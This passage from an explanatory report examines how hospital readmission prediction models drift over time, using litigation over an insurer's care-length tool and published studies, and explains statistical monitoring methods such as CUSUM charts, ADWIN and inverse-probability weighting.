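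Appeals work well for people who use them, but most don't. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 95% reversal rate doesn't show that nearly all the other denials were wrong. HHS OIG says the high rate indicates that some patients were initially denied care they needed. Current nursing home residents had 40% of their requests for skilled care denied, compared with 11% for everyone else.

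NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, and the insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. The company is also a defendant in a class action over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from the industry-critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, summarises the complaint. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against such denials but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

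The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the tool's projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, staff had a strong reason to follow the projection rather than correct it. That would remove the independent judgement that can make later errors cancel.

UnitedHealth disputes the main allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The court has not settled the question. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) describes the surviving claims as breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether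 the insurer kept its promise that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions.

The March order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, the increase doesn't show how much effect the tool had on its own.

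The court has not yet certified a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' certification motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may change. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. UnitedHealth filed a *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September.

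The surviving claims in the case concern who made the coverage decisions, not whether the tool became less accurate over time, so the case is not evidence of data drift.

### What overestimates cost

An inflated score usually brings a patient more help, but the extra referrals can delay care for patients who need it more. Suppose a home nursing team can start 20 new patients a week and normally gets 15 referrals. If a drifted model doubles the referrals to 30, the waiting list grows by ten a week. After four weeks, 40 people are waiting and a new patient waits two weeks for a first visit. Even a patient whose high score was right then goes without a visit for nearly half of the 30 days after discharge.

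If the call centre and the clinic use the same score, an overestimate makes their lists grow at the same time, so every backup is likely to be busy when the nursing team is full. If they made their decisions independently, the clinic might still have free appointments. The team can limit the harm by having a nurse review the waiting list and move the sickest patients to the front, though this leaves the nurse less time for visits.

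The Duke simulation leaves out the work of responding to extra alerts. In its equations, once red alerts outnumber the patients who would return, doubling the alerts halves the benefit of each one and leaves the total number of prevented readmissions the same. Sperber and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians largely stopped using tools that seemed irrelevant and interrupted their work. Roughly three in four red-flagged patients at Duke did not return. If drift adds more false alarms, staff may start to ignore the correct ones as well.

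An unneeded nursing-facility placement is harder to undo than an unneeded phone call. The patient spends days or weeks away from home and occupies a bed that someone else may be waiting for. A high readmission score alone is a poor reason to send her there, since a patient with advanced heart failure may be at high risk but still able to wash, dress and walk safely. If her score contributes to the decision to place her and the hospital keeps her while it looks for a bed, the longer stay can raise her score further.

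## Why routine performance checks miss the error

A nurse who visits a patient can see that one score was wrong, but only a check across many patients can show that the model has drifted. A hospital can do this by comparing past scores with actual readmissions and summarizing the result as an AUROC or an O:E ratio. Either measure can look normal when the scores are wrong or get worse when they are right.

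### A steady AUROC with more alerts

A uniform error leaves patients ranked in the same order, so the AUROC can't detect it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes models of delirium (sudden confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury trained at two German hospitals (a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen). Researchers ran the unchanged models on later patients, up to 2021. No model's AUROC differed significantly between years, but alerts increased in Nürtingen.

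| Nürtingen | AUROC, 2018 | AUROC, 2021 | Had the condition, 2018 | Had the condition, 2021 | Alerts, 2018 | Alerts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 0.976 | 0.962 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 0.963 | 0.956 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Kidney injury | 0.905 | 0.907 | 14.6% | 17.6% | 22.4% | 26.6% |

The sepsis model would have raised about 119 alerts per 1,000 patients in 2018 and 172 in 2021, although about 17 per 1,000 had sepsis in each year. The share of cases it missed stayed stable, so nearly all of the extra 53 alerts were false. The researchers think fuller records are the likely cause, because each patient's file held more observations over time. The files in Bad Oeynhausen also grew, but alert rates there hardly changed, so a good result at one hospital does not reliably predict a good result at another.

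Calibration in Nürtingen also shifted for delirium and sepsis, mostly among patients with higher predicted risks. It did not shift for kidney injury. The researchers suggest the difference may be because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values and the other two conditions from diagnosis codes.

They still found no significant loss of clinical usefulness using decision curve analysis, which counts the correct alerts and subtracts a fraction of the false ones. The fraction depends on the alert threshold. At Nürtingen's sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, 36 false alerts cancel out one correct alert, so 53 extra false alerts cancel out only about one and a half correct ones. This weighting may be reasonable for sepsis if staff can check every alert, but it would suit a readmission programme less well if its nurses could follow up only a fixed number of patients.

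### A Brier score that nearly doubled

Some studies add the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 if not. A perfect model scores 0. Unlike the AUROC, the Brier score gets worse when every risk is too high or too low. But it also depends on how common readmission is, which makes it easy to misread.

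In *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 57,677 stays at a large Chinese hospital from January 2021 to July 2025. They fitted separate models for returns within 15 and 30 days. The 30-day model had an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.074. In a test on 22,079 stays from 2024 and 2025, the AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.810, but the Brier score rose to 0.136.

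The model may still have ranked patients well while its predicted risks became wrong, but more readmissions could also raise the Brier score. A useful comparison is a model that gives every patient the average risk, p, which scores p(1 − p).

| Readmission rate in 2024–2025 | Brier score if everyone gets the average risk | What a score of 0.136 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | 0.097 | Worse than giving everyone the average |
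| 16.3% | 0.136 | No better than giving everyone the average |
| 22% | 0.172 | Clearly better than giving everyone the average |

The higher Brier score is weak evidence of drift. Guan and colleagues report a 30-day readmission rate of 10.9% for the whole dataset but give no rate for 2024 and 2025. It was probably higher in those years, since the odds of readmission for patients with the same recorded inputs were about 13 times as high in 2024 as in 2021, and six times as high in 2025. They also do not say whether the test results belong to the 15-day or the 30-day model. Stays from 2024 and 2025 seem to have been in the fitting data, so the test was not independent.

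The rise in the odds is more informative. For a patient with a 2% risk in 2021, 13 times the odds means a risk of about 21% in 2024. A model fitted in 2021 could have missed all of that increase and still ranked 2024 patients well. Guan and colleagues suggest several causes, including payment reform, a different mix of patients and the return to normal care after the pandemic. Their count also includes planned readmissions, which may explain some of the increase.

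### Opposite errors in different groups

An O:E ratio for the whole hospital can detect a uniform error, but it misses errors that cancel out between groups, as in the two-group example. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* found this pattern among 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. A model with no input for population group predicted 41 deaths, and 41 patients died. But 31 of those who died were Jewish, against 25.4 predicted (an O:E ratio of 1.22), and 10 were Arab, against 15.6 predicted (0.64).

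The totals agree exactly because the researchers fitted the model to these same patients, so the agreement is not a sign of a good model. The groups are small, and each ratio's confidence interval includes 1, although the difference in calibration between the groups was barely statistically significant. *Peeking into a black box* reports a similar split by insurance in another model of death in hospital. That model significantly underestimated risk for Medicare patients and slightly overestimated it for Medicaid patients. Both studies show that errors can cancel out, but neither followed a model as it aged, so they don't show that drift caused the errors.

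Readmission models can also have larger errors for some groups of patients than for others. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* applied several models, including one from CMS, to hospital records from Maryland and Florida. In Maryland, the CMS model predicted an average readmission rate of 10.5%, and the observed rate was 11.3%. Most of this small overall error came from low-income patients, whose observed rate was 12.7% and predicted rate was 10.7%. For other patients, the observed rate was 10.6% and the predicted rate was 10.4%. The comparison is rough because the CMS model scored fewer than half of the patients included in the observed rates.

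A model can have a large error for a small group that barely affects the average. Women had about 9% of the operations in the VA surgical study. If a model's O:E ratio were 1.00 for men and 1.30 for women, the overall ratio would be only about 1.03, assuming similar predicted rates for both.

Checking women separately would help, but the counts are small. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month, 9% of them women, might expect eight women to be readmitted. An O:E ratio of 1.30 would add two or three readmissions, about as much as the count typically varies by chance. Even with national data, Davis and colleagues had wide confidence intervals for women in their 2013 test.

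### Returns that come late or go elsewhere

Nobody can tell whether a 30-day prediction was right until the 30 days have passed or the patient returns. Suppose a hospital changes how it records diagnoses on 1 March. Patients who leave on 31 March complete their 30 days on 30 April, so the first full month of results arrives two months after the change. By then, a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month has scored about 2,000 patients with the drifted model.

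Checking sooner can cause a false alarm. On 1 April, patients who left on 2 March have had their full 30 days, but those who left on 30 March have had only two. If the hospital counted returns that day, its model would seem to overestimate risk. To avoid this, Guan and colleagues dropped 1,017 recent discharges without complete follow-up.

A hospital could get an earlier warning by tracking an outcome it can measure sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests testing a model of 30-day survival on survival at five days. For readmission, a hospital might count returns within a week or two. At the hospital Guan and colleagues studied, 87% of the returns within 30 days came in the first 15 days. But Guan and colleagues suggest that early returns depend more on hospital care and discharge planning, while later ones depend more on the course of the disease and care outside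 hospital. If home nursing got worse in the third week after discharge, an early count could miss the effect.

Another option is to monitor the data before outcomes arrive. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a team that did this with a model that predicts cancer patients' emergency visits within 30 days. Changes in the inputs or scores can reveal a problem early, but they don't show whether the predicted risks are still accurate.

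Some readmissions never appear in the records of the hospital that discharged the patient. *Data-driven insights into interhospital care fragmentation* found that 36% of 963,320 readmissions within 30 days among people aged 65 and over were to a different hospital. Some of these may have been transfers rather than new emergencies. The study also reports that the share rose from 36% in 2005 to 46% in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 36% over the whole period.

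Even so, these figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a hospital fitted its model when it saw 64% of its patients' returns and now sees 54%. Its O:E ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.84 even if the same number of patients came back. If the true number of returns rose by about 19%, the ratio would stay at 1.00 and would not show the increase.

The readmissions missing from a hospital's own records are disproportionately those of rural patients. Rural patients made up 26.5% of those readmitted to a different hospital, but 17.4% of those readmitted to the same one. Nearly half of rural patients' readmissions were to another hospital, compared with a third for everyone else. A hospital that tested a model on its own records would miss these readmissions and could wrongly conclude that the model overestimated rural patients' risk.

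Linked records would solve this problem, but many researchers still don't have them. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*, another recent Chinese study, reports a readmission rate of 13.0% but could count only returns to the same hospital.

### Better care or a worse model

Even with complete data, a drop in the O:E ratio from 1.00 to 0.90 could mean either that the hospital prevented one readmission in ten or that the model started to overestimate risk for some other reason.

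In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) examined the LACE+ scores that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville calculated in its record system for its patients from January 2018 to March 2022. The hospital had already calibrated LACE+ to its own population. For the first two and a half years, the monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O:E) varied without a significant trend. In the last year it may have started to fall, which could mean that care improved or that the model increasingly overestimated risk. The researchers also note that they may have missed readmissions to other hospitals.

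This result is reassuring on the whole, since the model mostly held steady over four years of daily use, while the VA surgical model drifted noticeably over ten. But the O:E ratio can stay steady even if the model overestimates risk for some risk groups and underestimates it for others, because those errors can cancel out.

The right response to a falling ratio depends on how the hospital uses the model. Vanderbilt used LACE+ to judge the quality of its care, not to choose patients for follow-up. For judging quality, Davis, Walsh and Matheny recommend maintaining the model at the widest relevant level, such as nationally, so that a change in one hospital's ratio can still reflect its care. For decisions about individual patients, they recommend keeping the model accurate locally.

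Using one set of scores both to judge a hospital's care and to choose patients creates a conflict. Suppose better discharge planning lowers the hospital's observed-to-expected (O:E) readmission ratio to 0.90. If the hospital recalibrates the model, the ratio returns to 1.00 and no longer shows the improvement. If it leaves the model alone, the ratio still shows the improvement, but patients' scores are too high. The hospital could avoid this by keeping an unchanged copy of the model to judge its care and a recalibrated copy to choose patients.

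A model's performance can also seem to change when staff start using it on different patients. Vanderbilt checks its model of suicidal thoughts and attempts by the number of flagged patients that staff must screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021 because the hospital had started to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the number was still about 22. A readmission model could show a similar jump if a hospital extended it to day-surgery patients, few of whom return.

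### When follow-up changes the outcome

Hospitals use readmission scores to prevent readmissions, so an accurate model can look wrong when the preventive care works. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) call such care an interfering medical intervention because it changes the outcome the model predicted.

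Suppose a model flags 400 patients and gives each a 25% risk of readmission. Follow-up prevents one in five of the readmissions that would otherwise occur.

| Situation | Model predicts | Would return without follow-up | Actually return | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is correct and follow-up works | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| True risk rises to 31.25% and follow-up works | 100 | 125 | 100 | 1.00 |
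| The model is correct but follow-up stops | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

In the first row, only 20% of the flagged patients return, so a correct model seems to overestimate risk. In the second, patients have become sicker and the model underestimates their risk, but its O:E ratio is a perfect 1.00. In the third, the patients haven't changed, but the hospital may have lost its follow-up nurses. A team that checked only the ratio would see the same apparent improvement, from 0.80 to 1.00, whether its patients had become sicker or its programme had collapsed.

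*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar illusion with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a high score by giving fluids and the patient's blood pressure holds, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

Follow-up can also lower the AUROC. Suppose the same hospital has 1,600 unflagged patients with an 8% risk, and the model gives everyone within each group the same score. Without follow-up, the AUROC is 0.63. When follow-up prevents 20 readmissions among flagged patients, the AUROC falls to 0.60, although the model ranks patients by their underlying risk as well as before. If the flagged patients' underlying risk then rises to 31.25%, the AUROC returns to 0.63.

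Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, tested this effect by altering the records used to evaluate a published model. They assumed that clinicians treated some flagged patients who had gone untreated, and that treatment prevented some of their bad outcomes. The AUROC fell further as clinicians treated these patients more often and as the treatment worked better, even though the model stayed the same. In another simulation, where a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%.

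The effect on a readmission model would probably be smaller, because follow-up after discharge doesn't work that well. With a programme as effective as Kaiser's in Northern California, patients correctly given a 25% risk of readmission would have an O:E ratio of about 0.91. If the model instead understated everyone's odds by a factor of 1.30, the ratio for patients given a 25% risk would be about 1.10 with the programme and 1.21 without it, so the programme would hide about half of the error.

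Results for unflagged patients should be more reliable. Ansari and colleagues show that the negative predictive value stays accurate if the model affects care only through its alerts. But a hospital most needs to know about the patients near or above its cut-off, whose care the score affects.

Checking only flagged patients who didn't receive follow-up can also mislead a hospital, because staff don't choose patients for follow-up at random. Having many such patients, as Kaiser did when it enrolled little more than a third of those flagged, doesn't fix this. If staff leave out patients who seem healthier, the patients without follow-up will return less often than the whole flagged group would have without it, and the model will again seem to overestimate risk. If staff mostly miss patients who are hard to reach, the model could instead seem to underestimate risk.

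Feng and colleagues simulated a 30-day readmission model whose flagged patients tended to get a follow-up clinic appointment within five days. They then suddenly raised patients' true risk and compared several ways of detecting the change. The check that ignored follow-up was the fastest when risk changed for everyone, but one of the slowest in other cases. It was fast partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started using the model, before any drift occurred. Methods that correct for treatment did not have this bias.

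Scores can also affect the decision to readmit. An emergency doctor who sees that a returning patient was recently marked high-risk may be more willing to admit her. Feng and colleagues list this as a possible source of bias but do not estimate its size. If it happens, a score that was too high can lead to a readmission that makes the score look right.

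## Monitoring methods and how long they take

A hospital can look for drift by checking the model's inputs, by comparing its predictions with actual readmissions, or by making the same comparison with a correction for the follow-up care patients received. Input checks can run every day. Both comparisons have to wait up to 30 days for each patient's outcome, and the corrected one also needs a record of who received follow-up care.

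| Method | Data it needs | What it produces | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitoring | Recent inputs and scores, plus the training data | A list of inputs whose values have shifted | Flags harmless shifts and misses changes in risk |
| Outcome monitoring | Scores and readmissions | An alarm when predictions and outcomes diverge | Slow, and follow-up distorts the outcomes |
| Monitoring that accounts for treatment | Scores, readmissions and each patient's follow-up | An alarm that follow-up alone should not set off | Rests on assumptions the hospital can't verify |

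### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

The hospital keeps the training values of every input as a reference. At regular intervals, it takes the values from a recent window, such as the past two weeks, and calculates how far they are from the reference. If the difference for any input passes a set limit, someone investigates. The hospital can compare the model's scores in the same way. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes this as a way to monitor a model when outcomes are not available. A count of alerts would have shown the change at the German hospital in Nürtingen, where sepsis alerts rose by nearly half while the AUROC held steady.

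The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a common measure of drift, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the training patients were under 70, compared with 30% of recent patients, and the gap is no larger at any other age, the statistic is 0.10. With 500 recent patients and a very large training set, any gap above about 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 50,000 recent patients, the threshold falls to about 0.006, so a change of less than one percentage point can trigger an alert. A busy hospital will therefore constantly find statistically significant shifts that are mostly too small to matter.

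*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic platform for monitoring Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The platform compares the past two weeks of data with the training data for each of the model's 126 inputs. It also shows how much each input contributes to the model, so the team can look first at shifts likely to affect the scores. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the platform would flag about six inputs even when nothing had changed.

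The platform found a real fault when the model's records showed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect heart damage. Doctors had adopted a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data, so the model was missing the results. The team found the problem without using patient outcomes, then linked the new code to the old input. But input monitoring is just as likely to find a shift that hardly affects anyone's score, as with the new enzyme kit that Noori and colleagues describe at Clalit.

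A pure concept shift is invisible to this method, because the inputs and scores still match the reference while patients' actual risk changes.

Changes in the scores are also hard to interpret without outcomes. Control Tower's average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues consider a functionally small trend. If they mean percentage points, the rise would be about 3.7 points over two years, which is a lot for a model that scores most patients near zero. More patients may have needed palliative care, or the scores may have drifted upwards. The team did not collect the outcomes needed to tell which had happened.

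*Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI*, a trade summary of a 2025 study by Subasri and colleagues in JAMA Network Open, concludes that monitoring without outcomes can maintain a model's performance when a hospital also updates the model. The hospital would still eventually need outcomes to confirm that an update had worked.

### Cumulative-sum charts

If a hospital monitors outcomes by testing the O:E ratio every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, instead keeps a running total and lets the hospital set the false-alarm rate for the whole period.

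To detect overestimates, the hospital updates the total each time it learns a patient's outcome:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + p_t − y_t − k)

p_t is the predicted risk of patient t, and y_t is 1 if that patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. The allowance k keeps small errors from adding up. The total C starts at 0 and never falls below 0, and the chart signals an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h. To detect underestimates, the hospital runs another chart with y_t − p_t in place of p_t − y_t.

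Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 9.3% and k is 0.01. A patient who stays out of hospital adds 0.083 to the total, and a patient who returns subtracts 0.917. If 9.3% of patients return, the total falls by an average of 0.01 per patient and keeps going back to zero. If only 7.3% return, the total rises by an average of 0.01 per patient until it reaches the limit.

With a limit of 18, the chart would give a false alarm in roughly 10% of runs of 4,000 patients. By a standard approximation, it would detect a sudden fall in the readmission rate from 9.3% to 7.3% after an average of about 1,450 patients. If the rate halved, detection would take about 470 patients on average. The hospital doesn't have to guess when the drift began, because resetting the total at zero has the same effect as trying every possible starting date and keeping the largest sum.

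A gradual drift is much harder to catch. The fall from 9.3% to 7.3% in the VA surgical study took ten years. If the gap between predicted and actual rates grows by 0.2 percentage points a year, it takes five years to exceed an allowance of one point, and until then the total tends to fall. With a smaller allowance, the total would start rising sooner, but the hospital would need a higher limit to avoid extra false alarms.

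### Dynamic calibration curves and ADWIN

A CUSUM chart for the whole hospital can miss a model that overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones, because the errors cancel. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, developed a method that follows errors across the whole range of scores. Davis and colleagues later used it to decide when to recalibrate the VA surgical models. In a simple form, it works like this:

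1. The hospital starts with a curve that converts the model's predicted risk, p, into a current estimate of the actual risk, c. The equation is logit(c) = α + β × logit(p). For a well-calibrated model, α is 0 and β is 1, so c equals p.
2. When a patient's outcome is known, the software compares it with c and adjusts α and β slightly. This is stochastic gradient descent, and a procedure called Adam controls the size of each adjustment.
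3. The software records the difference between p and c as that patient's calibration error.
4. A drift detector called ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a list of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the newer part is higher by more than chance would explain, it sounds an alarm and drops the older part.
5. The hospital uses the patients who remain in the window to update the model.

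A single patient moves the curve very little. Suppose a patient has a score of 20% and the curve also puts the actual risk at 20%. With a fixed step size of 0.01, the estimate falls to about 19.9% if the patient stays out of hospital and rises to about 20.4% if the patient returns. The upward step is four times as large as the downward one, so the curve stays where it is if one in five such patients returns. If one in six returns, it gradually moves down.

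ADWIN's window grows while errors are stable and shrinks when they change. Suppose the window holds 3,000 patients, and the average error is 0.4 percentage points for the first 2,000 and 1.8 points for the last 1,000. If that difference is large enough to set off the alarm, ADWIN drops the first 2,000 patients, and the hospital can recalibrate the model using only patients from after the change.

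A fixed window is simpler but mixes old and new patients for longer. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients that checked calibration in a window of 2,000 patients and moved the window forward 500 patients at a time. At a hospital with 500 discharges a month, that window would cover four months. If the readmission rate suddenly fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, the rate in the window would still be 8.8% a month later.

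Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version of ADWIN, which sounds an alarm only when calibration gets worse. They ran it on VA data averaging about 13,000 operations a month. A hospital with 500 discharges a month would need more than two years to collect that many cases.

The method can still miss errors and raise false alarms. If a model overestimates risk for men with a score of 20% and underestimates it for women with the same score, the errors can cancel at that point on the curve. Successful follow-up can also lower the curve at high scores, which the detector would flag as drift.

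### How many patients it takes

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, raises the question of how many patients a model must misclassify before a hospital can detect a fall in performance. For a sudden change in the readmission rate, a standard formula gives an approximate answer:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

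Here p₀ is the rate the model predicts and p₁ is the actual rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a predicted rate of 9.3% and an actual rate of 7.3%, n is about 1,550 discharges.

The table shows how long it would take to detect different changes at a hospital with 500 discharges a month, and in a group that makes up a tenth of those discharges. In each case, the hospital must also wait 30 days after the last patients are discharged to know whether they were readmitted.

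| Actual rate, when the model predicts 9.3% | Discharges needed | All patients, 500 a month | Group with 50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | about 6,420 | 13 months | 10.7 years |
| 7.3% | about 1,550 | 3.1 months | 31 months |
| 5.3% | about 360 | 3 weeks | 7 months |

The hospital would wait about four months in all for good evidence of the fall to 7.3%, and would score roughly 2,050 patients with the drifted model in that time. In the earlier threshold-rule example, an overestimate of about this size added 150 of every 1,000 patients to the follow-up list. At that rate, the hospital would flag about 300 patients unnecessarily over the four months.

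The wait for the smaller group is more serious because the hospital's coding, patient mix or model may have changed by the end of the 31 months. The test would then combine data collected under different conditions. Checking ten groups separately would also produce more false alarms.

A hospital can shorten the wait by accepting weaker evidence. If it tests only for overestimates and allows a 10% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 870 discharges instead of 1,550. That may be reasonable if an alarm only leads someone to look at the data, but not if it automatically changes the model. Hospitals that use the same vendor model could also pool their results. Ten similar hospitals could detect the fall in the small group in about three months, although pooling would hide a problem that affected only one of them.

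### Which changes deserve an alarm

In a dataset as large as 100,000 discharges, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between the predicted and actual readmission rates is statistically significant, but correcting it would change care for very few patients.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a tolerance for this reason. The hospital decides in advance how much performance loss it will accept, and an alarm is raised only when there is evidence that the loss exceeds that amount. "Statistically valid" means the method has a known error rate under stated assumptions. For a hospital checking many inputs and groups at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false.

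Their plan first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has worsened and then identifies the patients most affected. This order makes sense when outcomes are expensive to obtain, for example if a specialist has to review each scan. But a hospital already records readmissions to its own wards, so it has little reason to wait for a shift in the inputs before checking its model's calibration.

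Dolin and colleagues' position paper lists several unsolved problems. Tests on many inputs at once can have little power, and it is often unclear which test to choose. Choosing the tolerance is also a clinical decision. For a threshold rule, a hospital might base the tolerance on how many patients near the cut-off would gain or lose a service.

### Correcting for follow-up care

When follow-up prevents a readmission, all the outcome checks described so far can make it look as if the model overestimated the patient's risk. Staff don't choose at random which patients go without follow-up, and inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to patients who went without it even though most similar patients received it.

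Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of them frail. Without a follow-up visit, 40% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would be readmitted, or 30% overall. Staff book visits for 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

| | Without a visit | Returned | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10 | 4 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Sturdier | 40 | 8 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 50 | 10 |
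| All | 50 | 12 (24%) | | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Among patients without a visit, 24% are readmitted, which makes the model appear to overestimate risk. Weighting corrects the rate to 30%. However, each frail patient without a visit now counts as five people, so one extra readmission among them changes the result a lot. The more consistently staff follow the model, the larger the weights become and the more patients the hospital needs for a reliable estimate.

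### A simulated readmission model

Feng and colleagues' simulation is the most detailed comparison of such methods for readmission. In the simulation, a clinician either books each patient a follow-up visit within five days or discharges the patient with no additional follow-up. The model predicts the risk of readmission under each option, but the hospital sees the outcome of only the option the clinician chose.

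The researchers compared three criteria for deciding whether the model still works:

- Its average positive and negative predictive values stay above set levels.
- Those values also stay above set levels in groups chosen in advance.
- Its predictions are not too extreme for any group, meaning that the predicted risk is not further from 50% than the true risk, apart from a small tolerance.

All three criteria were monitored with CUSUM charts, which keep a running total. For instance, if the required positive predictive value is 24%, a flagged patient who isn't readmitted adds 0.24 to the total, and one who is readmitted subtracts 0.76. The charts for the two criteria based on predictive values also weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of getting the care that patient received.

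The team tested each criterion on two kinds of data. In the observed data, clinicians chose the treatment and followed the model closely. In the randomised data, visits were assigned at random, with known probabilities that still favoured the model's recommendation but less strongly. The researchers also ran a chart that did not correct for treatment.

Each run covered 4,000 patients, and the control limits held the chance of a false alarm to 10% over the whole run. In each of the 12 scenarios, the true risks suddenly changed at patient 500, by either 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected either patients with a visit or those without one. It applied to all of them, to a group that the charts were already tracking, or to a group that only partly matched a tracked one.

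The uncorrected chart was fast in some scenarios and slow in others. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the check for over-extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful, and it tended to lead by more when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the checks based on predictive values was always better than the other.

Randomisation helped only in some scenarios. Most patients in the observed data had no visit, so randomising gave more patients a visit and made changes in their risk easier to detect. It also left fewer patients without a visit, so the charts took longer to detect changes among them. Randomisation made little difference to the check on over-extreme predictions. Feng and colleagues conclude that running this check on observed data is reasonable, which would mean a hospital doesn't have to withhold visits at random.

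For readmission, the recommended check detects only underestimates in most patients, because their predicted risks are below 50%. If the model predicts 9.3% and the true risk is 7.3%, the prediction passes because it is closer to 50% than the true risk is. The check would miss the overestimation that appeared in most of the long-term studies, so a hospital would need to add a test for errors in the other direction.

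The simulation also favoured this check. The simulated shifts raised risks below 50% and lowered risks above 50%, which is the kind of error the check is designed to detect. Without a visit, about half of the simulated patients returned, far more than at a real hospital, and their outcomes were available without a 30-day wait. The results are useful for comparing the methods, but they don't show how quickly any of them would detect drift in practice.

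### Assumptions a hospital can't verify

Using observed data requires assuming conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same recorded information, those who got a visit would have fared the same without it as those who didn't get one. This fails if a nurse books visits for patients who seem confused but doesn't record the confusion. The patients without visits are then healthier than visited patients with the same records, and no analysis of those records can reveal the difference. Randomising which patients get visits removes the need for this assumption.

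Weighting also requires positivity, meaning every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each option. If staff book a visit for everyone with a score above 40%, the hospital never learns how those patients would fare without one. An accurate model makes this problem more likely because staff have more reason to follow it. The check for over-extreme predictions doesn't need positivity, but it has little power to detect changes in patients who rarely receive a given option.

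Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler approach in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. The hospital monitors only patients who got no extra treatment and compares those with the same predicted risk over time. This works under conditional exchangeability. It also works if staff select patients for treatment for reasons missing from the record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

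Suppose patients with a score of 25% would return 25% of the time without follow-up, but those whom staff choose not to follow up return only 20% of the time because they are healthier. If their rate rises to 26% while this 5-point bias stays the same, the hospital can correctly infer that the true risk has risen by 6 points. But if staff start to rely on the score instead of their own judgement, the patients who get no follow-up are no longer healthier than others with the same score, and their rate rises from 20% to 25% although nobody's risk has changed.

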